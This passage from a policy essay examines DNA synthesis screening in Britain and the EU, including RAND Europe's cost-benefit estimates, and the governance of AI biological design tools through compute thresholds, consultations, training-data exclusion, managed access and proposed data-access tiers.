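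### The 2023 workshop

In October 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, ran a workshop for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then the science ministry. Participants came from universities, companies and policy organisations. Nelson and Rose, in *Report launch*, set out the four stages that CLTR recommended afterwards:

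1. Write guidance that sets basic standards for checking customers and sequences, and explain how to report a suspicious order.
2. Provide shared resources, such as screening databases, so that suppliers bear less of the cost.
3. Identify best practice by setting performance standards for software and having testers try to get past it.
4. Make screening a legal duty and add financial incentives to help suppliers comply.

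Writing the tests before imposing the legal duty lets suppliers know what counts as an adequate check before they can be punished for falling short. The US policy of November 2026 set the duty first and gave the standards agency about a year to write the tests.

Parliament consulted some of the same people. In April 2024 a House of Lords committee questioned Sophie Rose of CLTR and Piers Millett, who runs the non-profit screening organisation IBBIS, at a public hearing (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024)). Both know the subject well but work for organisations that exist to promote biosecurity.

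### What the British guidance asks

DSIT completed the first stage in October 2024. Its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) applies to suppliers, resellers, makers of benchtop synthesizers and the scientists who buy from them. Suppliers should screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, the same threshold as in the US policy. They should collect the customer's name, address and purpose, plus at least one further item, such as a publication record, the name of a biosafety officer or a VAT (sales tax) number. A VAT number shows that a business exists but is weak evidence that it has a reason to handle pathogen genes, so screening relies heavily on the closer check that follows when an order contains a sequence of concern.

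British law already places duties on buyers. Under a 2001 anti-terrorism act, anyone who wants to keep or use a listed pathogen or toxin must first notify the Home Office, and breaking the rules can bring up to five years in prison. The list includes DNA from a listed microbe that would make another organism more dangerous to people, so it covers more than the US select agent rules do. A separate order requires a licence for certain animal pathogens. The guidance tells suppliers to ask customers for proof that they have notified the Home Office or obtained the licence. Suppliers that follow it help enforce existing law, but they face no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

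DSIT also addressed split orders, which the US workshops had given low priority. It encourages each supplier to check whether the pieces in all of a customer's orders, including short ones, fit together. For pieces ordered from several companies, DSIT could only invite researchers and industry to develop a method that respects privacy and intellectual property.

The UK government's *Governance of Engineering Biology* (2025) explains why officials started with voluntary guidance. They thought easier access to synthetic DNA might bring "a small increase in biosecurity risk", wanted to avoid unnecessary burdens on companies, and saw guidance as a way to test the safeguards. They left open the option of regulation. The government was replying to the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert body that advises ministers on new technology. The council wanted rules to depend on a product's properties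 instead of the technology behind it. Officials partly agreed, but cited synthetic DNA as a case where a rule might have to target the technology. That is reasonable because there is no finished product to assess when a laboratory orders DNA.

### The advisory panel and the survey

The UK government set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council in September 2023 to give formal advice on responsible innovation, and renamed it the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel in January 2025. Lord Vallance, a science minister, chaired the panel in July 2026, and it had recently added a second group of outside experts. A minister who chairs his own advisers hears them directly and can act quickly. But members may be reluctant to criticise a policy in front of the person responsible for it, and nobody outside government controls the agenda.

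CLTR, which has a seat on the panel, presented its cost-benefit study of screening to the panel and the ministry in January 2026. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view of the study, Vallance (2026), in *Genetics*, replied that the ministry had heard the presentation and was still monitoring uptake of the guidance, but he gave no opinion on the findings.

To measure uptake of the guidance, DSIT commissioned RAND Europe, the European arm of the US research organisation, to survey suppliers and users of synthetic DNA. The survey closed at the end of January 2026. RAND Europe promised not to share individual answers with DSIT and said that admitting to little or no screening would have no consequences, which made honest answers more likely than in a government inspection. However, suppliers that ignore the guidance are the least likely to complete a voluntary 20-minute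 questionnaire about it, so the results may overstate how many screen.

### Ministers consider a law

In July 2026 the UK government gave itself 12 months to decide whether to turn the guidance into law. In its yearly progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), it also promised to look at options for legislation on the risks of AI-enabled biology. The report said that the survey's findings would inform the next version of the British approach and that officials had discussed screening with their EU counterparts.

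Andy Burnham then became prime minister and disbanded the technology department, so other officials will have to take over the guidance. In August Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, that the new ministers were considering a law too. One option was to amend existing legislation to require suppliers to establish who their customers were and report warning signs. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large collections of genome data. According to the story, a British law would have limited effect unless other centres of DNA synthesis adopted similar rules.

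### The AI Biosecurity Lab and its donors

In October 2026 the UK government announced a new source of expertise, the AI Biosecurity Lab. It will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will also help the medicines regulator work out how to regulate medicines designed with AI, but it will not write rules itself.

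The government put the lab's backing at up to £300 million, of which £100 million is public money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing, credits for using its models, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will join as research partners.

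Credits are useful to a lab that plans to run a lot of AI, but they are worth less than cash. A company sets the price of its own credits, so a £100 million gift may cost it much less than £100 million. Credits cannot pay a virologist or equip a laboratory, so public money and any philanthropic donations will have to cover those costs. A lab that builds its methods around one company's model also has a problem if the company raises its prices, restricts access or withdraws the model. Two rival donors reduce this risk.

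The lab's dependence on its donors matters for consultation because the government is also considering rules on what AI models may do in biology. The lab's scientists will know better than most officials what the models can do, so ministers will want to ask them. But the scientists may find it hard to recommend strict limits on companies that supply two-thirds of their launch funding. The lab will have a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities. The committee would be a better safeguard if some members had no ties to the donors and the government published the terms of the gifts.

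### What the EU Biotech Act proposes

The European Commission's proposed European Biotech Act is mainly meant to strengthen the EU's biotechnology and biomanufacturing industries. It also contains the EU's first plan for compulsory DNA screening and calls for oversight of the risks from AI tools that design biological molecules. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) examines this part of the bill.

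When one law both promotes an industry and controls its misuse, a company that dislikes the controls may still support the bill for its other provisions. Drug companies had little to gain from the biological weapons protocol. The risk is that negotiators trade away safeguards to win support for other parts of the bill.

No EU law currently requires screening. RAND Europe estimates that about 150 companies in the EU make custom DNA or RNA, and their checks vary. The Commission proposed a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Under a directive, each country would write its own version, and a customer could then order from the country with the weakest one. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both approve the text. In early 2026 they were still negotiating and had not settled whom the screening duty would cover, who would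 enforce it or how it would fit with export controls.

A 2019 EU law on chemicals that can be made into explosives gives some idea of how enforcement of DNA screening might work. It requires sellers to check the buyer's identity and purpose, keep records, and report suspicious purchases to a national contact point within 24 hours. Evaluations of an earlier version found that some sellers did not know about the rules, countries enforced them unevenly, and online sales were hard to control. DNA screening is likely to face the last two problems, since customers order DNA online and often from another country.

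Most of the suppliers that RAND Europe interviewed wanted compulsory screening, for the same competitive reason as the large US suppliers. Some worried about the effect on small firms, or that customers would buy benchtop machines to avoid screening. Others had noticed no loss of business. The suppliers also feared that a limit below 50 nucleotides would flag many orders for diagnostic tests.

The interviews also showed that suppliers had someone to contact about a suspicious order in Britain and the United States but not in the EU, and that they did not know what the authorities did with reports. The EU could fix this at little cost without waiting for the Act. RAND Europe's description of its interviewees mentions suppliers, officials, a screening expert and a university researcher but no drug company, although drug companies would bear some of the cost of delays.

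### Two estimates of the benefits

CLTR published its study of compulsory screening in Britain in December 2025. Using the government's standard method for comparing costs and benefits, it found that each £1 spent on screening orders longer than 50 base pairs would yield about £3.50 in security benefits, from a lower chance of pandemics, toxin releases and other incidents. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) use this result to argue for a US law, reasoning that few of the inputs are specific to Britain. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists they interviewed thought the biggest burden of screening was not knowing how much is enough. A law with a clear standard could reduce that uncertainty, which voluntary guidance tends to leave in place.

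A ratio of 3.5 means that screening would still pay for itself if the true benefits were only about 30% of the estimate. That margin is small, because experts' estimates of pandemic risk have differed by factors of thousands or more. CLTR also found that the net benefit to Britain would be six times larger if screening improved worldwide, so Britain's gain depends a good deal on whether other governments act.

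RAND Europe adapted CLTR's model to the EU and compared three options. Under the voluntary option, the Commission would publish a code of conduct. The conditional option, much like the US policy, would require researchers with EU grants to buy from suppliers that screen. The mandatory option would bind all suppliers and professional users, as the Biotech Act proposes.

The model multiplies several estimates to get the yearly benefit of each option:

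- The chance of a disaster. For an event as harmful as COVID-19, RAND Europe assumes about 1% in 2027, rising as the DNA market grows. It based this on a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, which it cites as putting the yearly chance at 1.5% with current AI.
- The chance that the disaster starts in the EU with a DNA order.
- The chance that screening stops it. The model assigns half the risk to accidents and half to attacks. About half of the accident risk comes from laboratories that already have approval to handle dangerous pathogens, and screening would not affect these. It would stop nearly all accidents elsewhere.
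- The harm. A COVID-scale event would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion, counting lost years of healthy life as well as economic damage.

The model also includes smaller outbreaks, farm diseases and attacks with agents that do not spread, but most of the benefit comes from preventing large pandemics. RAND Europe ran the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing new values for more than 200 uncertain inputs. The average yearly results over ten years were as follows.

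| Option | Attacks stopped | Cost per year | Benefit per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | 1% | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million |
| Funding conditions | 6% | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million |
| Mandatory regulation | 35% | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion |

The study's summary gives €4.6 billion as the average net benefit of the mandatory option, but that is the figure for 2036.

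The large gap between the last two options comes from how the model treats skilled attackers, who keep trying suppliers until one fails to check them. If an attacker can safely approach three suppliers and half of all suppliers screen properly, the attacker has an 88% chance of finding one that does not. If nine in ten screen, the chance falls to 27%. The first half of the market to start screening therefore cuts the attacker's chances by 12 points, and the next 40% cuts them by about 60 points. Funding conditions leave too many suppliers outside the rule to have much effect on skilled attackers. Even the mandatory option lets about two-thirds of attacks through, mostly because attackers can order from outside the EU.

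### What the costs include

Under the mandatory option, the largest cost is legitimate work that researchers abandon, delay or move abroad, at about €310 million a year. Suppliers' screening costs come next, at about €270 million. RAND Europe estimates that private costs would equal about 20% of the value of the DNA market. Since DNA usually accounts for less than 1% of a research budget, the total cost of research would rise by at most 0.2%.

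RAND Europe expects cautious suppliers to flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders and release nearly all of them after a check. It assumes that the EU would lose 0.6% of its orders in total and that each lost order would cost €1,000 on average. This is probably the weakest cost estimate. Most lost orders would matter little, but one that delayed a medicine by several months could cost far more than the average. RAND Europe says it did not fully count such long-term effects on innovation. Drug companies could have helped to estimate them.

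Nearly half of the benefit of mandatory screening comes from preventing accidents rather than attacks. This figure depends on the assumption that laboratories without approval would otherwise order dangerous sequences often enough to cause pandemics, and there is little direct evidence for that. Even if the accident benefit were zero, mandatory screening would still return about €3.50 for each €1 spent.

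### Which assumption matters most

The result depends most on the chance of a COVID-scale event. RAND Europe worked out how far each main assumption would have to change before the mandatory option stopped being worthwhile in 2036.

| Assumption | RAND Europe's estimate | Not worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a COVID-scale event, 2027 | about 1% to 1.5% | below 0.06% |
| Harm to the EU from such an event | €12 trillion to €28 trillion | below €1 trillion |
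| Research lost or moved abroad | 0.6% | above 11% |

Compliance would also have to fall below 20%. About 7% of the 1,000 runs ended with a net loss, usually because the randomly drawn chance of a pandemic was low. That 7% reflects the spread of the researchers' estimates, so it is not the probability that the policy will fail.

These limits overstate the margin for error because RAND Europe changed only one assumption at a time. The chance and the harm are multiplied together, so if each were a fifth of its estimate, the benefit from preventing large pandemics would fall by a factor of 25. The rule would then cost more than it saved, even though neither assumption would be near its own limit.

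### What such figures can settle

Later experience is unlikely to show whether RAND Europe was right. Dividing the average benefit of €4.1 billion by the roughly €20 trillion harm of a COVID-scale pandemic gives about a 1 in 5,000 chance that the rule prevents one in any given year, or 1 in 500 over ten years. If every estimate were correct, Europeans would spend about €6.6 billion over the decade and almost certainly prevent no pandemic. The rule resembles fire insurance, which most householders never need, except that insurers can set prices from records of past fires and regulators have no comparable record.

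The break-even points are more useful than the ratios because experts can judge them more easily. An expert may not know whether the yearly chance is 0.5% or 1.5% but be quite sure that it is above 0.06%. Some experts will still disagree, as they did by a far wider margin over the bird flu experiments.

The figures are more useful for comparing the options. All three return between about €5 and €7 for each €1 spent, so overestimating pandemic risk would weaken the case for all three about equally. Based on RAND Europe's averages, the mandatory option has the largest net benefit at almost any level of risk that justifies screening. The choice then depends mainly on how easily an attacker could get round each option, which testers can measure by placing trial orders.

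A cost-benefit ratio does not determine who should pay for a benefit that goes to the public, or how much more than a catastrophe's expected cost a society should pay to avoid it. Someone who thinks that losing millions of lives at once is worse than losing the same number gradually could reasonably support screening even if its estimated benefits were slightly lower than its costs.

Ministers should also not count the two studies as independent evidence. The studies share a model and an author, Richard Bruns. CLTR had recommended a legal duty to screen two years before it published its estimate, and RAND says that Sentinel Bio, which funds work to expand screening, commissioned the EU study. This doesn't make the results wrong, and RAND Europe published the break-even points, so critics can easily put in their own numbers. But a third estimate from people who start out sceptical would be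 more useful than another version of the same model.

### The five questions for Britain and the EU

British officials consulted biosecurity specialists, suppliers and academics. CLTR had an unusually large role because it ran the workshop, sat on the panel and supplied the cost-benefit study. Officials also surveyed 3,000 adults in 2024, who knew little about engineering biology but tended to be optimistic about it. In both the UK and the EU, it would have been most useful to hear more from small suppliers and drug companies, because the main uncertainty about costs concerns them.

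Britain consulted early, with a workshop a year before the guidance and a survey of users' experience before ministers had decided on a law. RAND Europe published its EU study in March 2026, three months after the Commission's proposal, which was too late to influence the first draft but in time to influence the negotiators.

In Britain, ministers decide whether to propose a law and can ignore the panel's advice. In the EU, no single body can impose a rule, so making one takes longer than issuing a White House policy. But a later leader could not cancel an EU rule alone, the way the 2024 US framework was cancelled.

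The survey protected companies' secrets well by keeping their answers anonymous. Britain was less careful about conflicts of interest. CLTR's expertise justifies its seat on the panel, but the panel also needed someone whose job was to find mistakes in CLTR's estimate. The AI Biosecurity Lab will face a similar problem with its donors.

The British guidance has probably cost little and prevented little, because suppliers that find it burdensome can ignore it. In RAND Europe's model, voluntary guidance in the EU stops only 1% of attacks. If Britain or the EU makes screening compulsory, officials could replace several of the estimates with measurements, such as the share of orders that suppliers flag, the time it takes to clear them and the number of customers who go abroad.

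## AI tools that design proteins, genomes and drugs

In March 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, disclosed that an AI model it had built to find medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Nobody made the molecules. Checks on DNA orders would not have stopped anyone who tried, because chemists make small molecules like these without DNA.

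Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, prompted the discovery by inviting the company to explain how drug-discovery AI could be misused. The invitation was for a conference the laboratory holds every two years on new science that could affect weapons treaties. The company's scientists had used computers to look for medicines for decades and had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but they wrote that they had never thought about misuse. They probably would not have responded to a general call for comments, because they did not know they had anything to report.

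Spiez and the journal also limited what became public. Ekins, the company's chief executive, says in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez reviewed and approved the article before he and his three co-authors submitted it. They had already left out details of their approach, and the editor and reviewers cut more. The reviewers could still read the withheld details, so they could check the work independently.

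The paper called on scientific societies to discuss misuse, universities to teach ethics to computing students, and companies to adopt a code of conduct modelled on The Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists. It also suggested a hotline for reporting people who design toxic molecules for non-medical purposes, and online services that would let others use a model without receiving the software. The company promised to restrict its own future models in this or a similar way. In 2023 the same authors expanded the list to ten measures, including regulation to limit access to the tools.

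Officials soon contacted Ekins. He says he heard from the White House's science and security staff in March 2022 and from the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls, in June. That month he was also invited to a workshop where the OPCW discussed uses of AI in chemistry. The OPCW's scientific advisers later set up a working group on AI. A US defence agency asked him for a presentation, the FBI phoned him, and in 2023 he went to Brazil for the State Department.

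In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) found the alarm unreasonable and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons. He had a point, because the company had only predicted that the molecules would be toxic and had not checked whether anyone could make them. But inspectors and export officials rely on lists of known chemicals, and software that proposes unknown ones makes those lists less useful. Ekins later asked whether the work should have been done, although publishing it had drawn attention to the problem. He also worried that officials might use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

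### The computing threshold of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 contained the first US attempt at a rule for biological AI models. Developers of the most powerful AI models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the Commerce Department. The order identified these models by the number of arithmetic operations needed to train them. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10²³. A hundred chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the lower threshold in about 12 days.

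The order gave no reason for choosing 10²³, a stopgap until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. In December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* described it as the current frontier, roughly the size of the largest biological models. The threshold therefore singled out large models, though nobody had shown that models became dangerous at that size.

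Specialists had some chance to comment, but only after the order came out. In late November 2023 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought together AI companies, officials and biosecurity experts to discuss biological risks, according to its *Center for Health Security Responds to NIST RFI*.

A computing threshold is practical because a developer can work out a model's computing use before training starts, an official can check it without knowing biology, and publishing the threshold gives nothing away to an attacker. But protein designers thought it selected the wrong models. In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) called computing power a "flawed proxy" for the danger of a biological model. They wrote for members of Rosetta Commons, a consortium whose protein design software many laboratories use. They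 argued that the worrying abilities often depend on precise biochemical knowledge, which a small model can get from the right data. Under a computing threshold, the developer of a large model trained on harmless enzymes would have to report it, while the developer of a small model trained on dangerous viruses would not.

The Johns Hopkins centre thought the threshold could still be useful as one of three triggers for review, alongside training on highly sensitive data and a developer's own claims about dangerous abilities. It also wanted officials to revise the number regularly, because better algorithms and chips reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. If the amount needed halved every year, matching a model that took 10²³ operations in 2023 would take only an eighth of that in 2026, and the developer would no longer have to report it.

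The threshold also failed to deal with retraining, because training a large published model further on new data takes far less computing than the original developer needed. The rule's burden was light and fell mainly on a few well-funded developers, who only had to file reports, but it would have missed many of the models that specialists worried about. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed, before anyone had time to improve the threshold or find out what could be learned from the reports.

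### The request for information

Before the revocation, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, had started a wider consultation. It published *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) on 4 October and gave the public two months to reply. Stephanie Guerra, who later led RAND's work on layered safeguards, was the contact for questions.

The request covered models that analyse, predict or generate chemical and biological sequences, structures or functions. It had five topics:

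- how to test these models for dangerous abilities;
- how to reduce the risk of misuse;
- what happens when several models work together or control an automated laboratory;
- how the models could strengthen or weaken existing safeguards, such as DNA screening;
- what research and cooperation the field needs.

One of the questions was how to involve experts and other stakeholders in assessing risk and how to collect their feedback. The consultation was early and its questions were open, so replies could have influenced almost any part of a future rule. However, the institute said it would post every relevant comment without redaction, which gave drug companies a reason not to describe confidential projects and virologists a reason not to explain which outputs would be most dangerous.

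### How the replies differed

Respondents largely agreed that methods for testing biological design tools for danger were underdeveloped, but they differed over what to do in the meantime. EBRC's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) described the methods as not yet well established, and the Johns Hopkins centre found very few public ones.

The protein designers wanted safeguards in proportion to demonstrated risk. Curtis and colleagues argued that the field's usual test for chatbots, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, does not work for design tools. A chatbot's user may reveal a purpose in words, but a design tool receives a string of letters or a set of coordinates. A tool that withheld some protein structures would also fail at its job. They argued that one test could not cover tools as different as AlphaFold2, which predicts the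 shapes of proteins, and RFdiffusion, which creates new ones. They wanted any assessment to consider who might realistically attack and why that person would use a design tool instead of an older method.

Protein designers also had benefits to defend. South Korea and the United Kingdom had approved a COVID-19 vaccine that was based on a computer-designed protein and had outperformed AstraZeneca's vaccine in clinical tests. For its reply, Rosetta Commons (2025) held a roundtable in the United States and a workshop in Copenhagen, then surveyed its wider membership. About half the respondents had come across a published article whose safety or security implications concerned them. Respondents were divided on whether restrictions are sometimes justified. Because people chose whether to answer, the survey is better evidence that protein designers disagree than of how many hold each view.

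The Johns Hopkins centre wanted the institute to act on the most serious risks first. It proposed a standard set of tests for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, such as designing viruses that evade immunity. Developers could adapt tests they already use to measure performance, which would make the work cheaper. The centre also wanted methods for checking whether a model's training data included sensitive material, and rules for sharing powerful models.

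EBRC, whose members engineer biological systems, took a position between these. It wanted the government to work with the scientists concerned to define dangerous abilities, then send publicly funded projects that might reach them to a panel of AI and biosecurity experts. It was less willing to restrict data and thought that controlling access to public datasets was "likely not feasible". EBRC also warned that an attacker could learn from detailed test results which tools to use and how to get round their safeguards, and it suggested limiting access to those details.

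AI companies saw a different gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) focused on what happens when chatbots operate specialised biology tools, the part of the problem the companies knew best because they build chatbots. It asked for research on how attackers might combine the two, and wanted people with laboratory experience to help write the scenarios. It also proposed tests, but no binding limits on the companies' products. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) was stricter, supporting mandatory evaluations and possibly licences for some models. The centre, an advocacy group, would not have had to comply with either.

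Few of the published replies came from drug companies. Some Rosetta Commons members work in private laboratories, but their joint reply dealt mainly with openness and research, and less with what a review would cost a company. Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, had already supported limits on access. A company that sells its software and controls who gets it loses less from such limits than a university laboratory that depends on free tools. His support is therefore valuable as a technical judgement but is weak evidence of how much the limits would burden others.

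### What the institute did with the replies

The institute had no duty to answer the replies and had promised only that they might inform its approach. By contrast, the health department published its reasons for accepting or rejecting comments when it issued its DNA screening guidance in 2010.

On 15 January 2025, NIST asked for comments on an updated draft guide to managing the risk of misuse of dual-use foundation models, according to Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025). These are the large general models covered by the executive order that President Trump revoked five days later. In March, EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025) supported the draft but asked the institute to work with scientists to better characterise the risks of specialised chemical and biological tools. Those risks had been the main subject of the 2024 request.

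The same month, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the new administration to have the institute or its equivalent develop biosecurity tests and standards for AI models. The government later reorganised the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. No US rule for biological design tools followed, and the 2026 policy on dangerous research exempts purely computational work in most cases. The replies are a useful record of what specialists thought, but they had little effect on policy, mainly because the order behind the work was revoked seven weeks after the deadline.

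### Developers' voluntary commitments

No rule is in force, so developers make most of the decisions themselves. In 2024, protein designers published a statement of values, principles and voluntary commitments, and more than a hundred scientists had signed it by October. Among other things, they promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and not to do research likely to cause overall harm.

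Like the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, the 2024 statement came from scientists who do the work and could act on it at once. It also applies to scientists in any country, including those without government grants. But the 1974 letter asked colleagues to stop two specific types of experiment, and others could see whether they complied. Most of the 2024 promises depend on each signatory's own judgement about what is harmful, and nobody checks. The commitment on DNA suppliers is the easiest to verify, because invoices show where a laboratory bought its DNA. That commitment would have the most effect if it reached scientists not covered by the November 2026 US policy, such as those with private funding.

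### Leaving pathogen data out of training

A developer can also make a model less capable of designing viruses by leaving them out of its training data. The company behind ESM3, which generates proteins, compared versions of the model trained with and without potentially concerning viral proteins. The version trained without them did worse on viral proteins but not unduly worse on others. The developers of Evo 2, which works on whole genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. As a result, Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

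This protection may not last long. Within weeks of the first Evo model's release without such viruses, researchers restored some of them through further training, according to EBRC. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that Evo 2 became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen after researchers, including some of the paper's authors, trained it on the 110 human viruses mentioned earlier. These results show that the model regained some ability, but not that it could design a dangerous virus.

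Leaving data out therefore works best against a user who cannot retrain the model. Retraining requires suitable data, computing power and skill, and AI agents increasingly supply the skill. Leaving data out also hinders vaccine researchers, who need the abilities that the developer removed. EBRC notes that experts are divided about the practice. Where data are scarce, omitting some of them can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to viruses.

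These results suggest that omitting data has a measurable effect, but that the effect is easy to reverse as long as anyone can download the missing data. If so, that is a reason to consider controlling the most dangerous data as well as the models.

### Managed access to design tools

Under managed access, a developer can keep a powerful tool on its own computers and decide who may use it. ESM3 comes in three sizes, and its developers released the smallest to everyone and offered the larger ones on request. Google DeepMind first released AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, only as an online service limited to ten submissions a day.

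Many academics objected that they could not properly review a model they could not run themselves. DeepMind then released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the trained model. Applicants must identify themselves, so access is a compromise between an open release and a closed service. Curtis and colleagues write that DeepMind's promise to release the model within six months of the complaints raised doubts about its original reasons for withholding it.

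Carter and Wheeler interviewed more than 20 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) paper *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* and recommended several trials. One would create a shared platform that checks users on behalf of many developers, so that a small university laboratory would not have to do it alone. Another would study why users choose one way of getting a tool over another. Governments would benefit from knowing this before they write rules, because a scientist who finds an approved service too slow may use an older tool that has no checks.

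They also proposed attaching a signed record of the design process to each design, so that a DNA supplier that received an order for an unfamiliar protein could see how the customer had arrived at it. NTI continued the discussion in autumn 2024 with more than 50 experts in two working groups. Teran, writing for NTI, reports that a project to develop standards for these records was under way. The first group also wanted tools to check a protein's structure or predicted function, because a design can be dangerous without resembling any known sequence.

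Managed access protects against retraining better than omitting training data does, because users who never receive the model cannot train it further. But it covers only tools whose developers adopt it, and many capable tools are already free to download, so it is more useful for the next generation of models than for the current one.

### Data tiers

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data that future models will learn from. They reason that computing power and code are easy to get, whereas experiments on pathogens are expensive and need expertise. They sort new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

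| Level | Data, in outline | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
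| 4 | Data on variants with traits more dangerous than those of natural viruses | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where researchers bring their software to the data and staff check the results before anything leaves. Medical researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records. Training a large AI model inside one would need far more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a platform that small laboratories could use.

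The scheme would not restrict data that is already public, which makes it easier to introduce but limits its short-term effect. It would also lift controls on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

The paper presents the levels as hypotheses that need testing. The levels rest on the assumption that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, not only their genetic sequences, to become dangerous. If large models can learn enough from sequences alone, levels 2 to 4 would protect the wrong data. Several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function.

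Level 1 is also broader than the paper's phrase "narrow subset" suggests. It would cover new sequences from ordinary plant and animal viruses, which farm laboratories collect routinely. Its proposed controls are light, but every virology laboratory would have to work out how they applied. A government would need to consult those laboratories, as well as biosecurity specialists, before adopting level 1.

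More than 100 researchers at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI, but they did not endorse these particular levels.

### The objection from open science

Scientists who defend openness argue on practical as well as moral grounds, saying that other researchers find errors in a model by running it and build better tools from shared code and data. Curtis and colleagues complain that when a journal publishes a model without its code, the article serves as company publicity and nobody can reproduce the result. Most respondents to their survey did not believe the safety reasons developers gave for restricting access to protein design tools.

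This distrust is reasonable because a company that keeps a model private may prevent misuse but also stops rivals from copying its product. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. The best remedy would be an assessment of the risk by someone outside the company, with a published summary, as EBRC proposed for publicly funded models. If the assessor found little danger, the company could still keep its model private but could no longer cite biosecurity as the reason.

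EBRC also objected that researchers in different countries share results freely. If one source closed its data, others could repeat the experiments and publish the results, so the restriction would waste money and do little for security. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme needs other leading scientific countries to adopt similar rules. They also argue that controlling a small amount of data could allow more openness elsewhere, because developers would have less reason to withhold a model if nobody could easily obtain the data needed to retrain it for harmful purposes.

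That argument is sound for new kinds of measurement that only a few laboratories can make, but much weaker for virus genomes, which thousands of laboratories can sequence. The case for controls is therefore strongest at levels 3 and 4, where they would also affect the fewest scientists.

### Slow and arbitrary committees

Researchers who accept the principle may still dread the committee that decides on their request. NIH already has such committees for human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that they can take months, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, obscure or apparently meant to block disfavoured lines of research. The decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

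Delays add up even when every request is eventually approved. If a committee received 600 requests a year and took three months over each, about 150 research teams would be waiting at any time. Nobody would record the loss if a team working on an antiviral drug redesigned its project to avoid the controlled data.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose several remedies:

- The rules would define controlled data in technical terms, such as virus family and type of measurement, so that similar cases get the same answer.
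- Researchers would have a guaranteed deadline for decisions and could appeal to a neutral body.
- An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules. NIH would not run the system permanently, because it funds much of the research.
- The rules would apply to all scientists, including those in private companies.

Deadlines and appeals would address the complaints about NIH directly, but only if the board had enough staff. An overworked committee facing a deadline can refuse everything doubtful or approve everything without reading it. The US government has already missed its main deadline for guidance on gain-of-function research. Clear technical definitions would probably help more, because fewer cases would need a committee. But the definitions would cover only the data that somebody thought to include, a weakness they share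 with the select agent list, so under the proposal the board would revise them regularly.

Researchers from the Johns Hopkins centre and RAND, which have both long argued for stronger biosecurity, helped write the proposal. Its account of NIH's committees is more persuasive because it weakens the case for the kind of system they want to build.

### What has changed since the 2024 request

The discussion became less hypothetical in September 2025, when Samuel King and colleagues first released a study in which they used the Evo AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses, and a mixture of them overcame resistance in three strains of *E. coli*. Doctors could eventually use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

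These bacterial viruses cannot infect people and are much simpler than most human viruses, but the study shows that a model can design a whole working genome, not just a single protein. About 95% of the designs failed, so the researchers still needed a laboratory to find the ones that worked. This supports keeping strong checks on DNA orders and laboratory work. The study also matters for the data tiers because the models were trained on genetic sequences, not on measurements of what each virus does.

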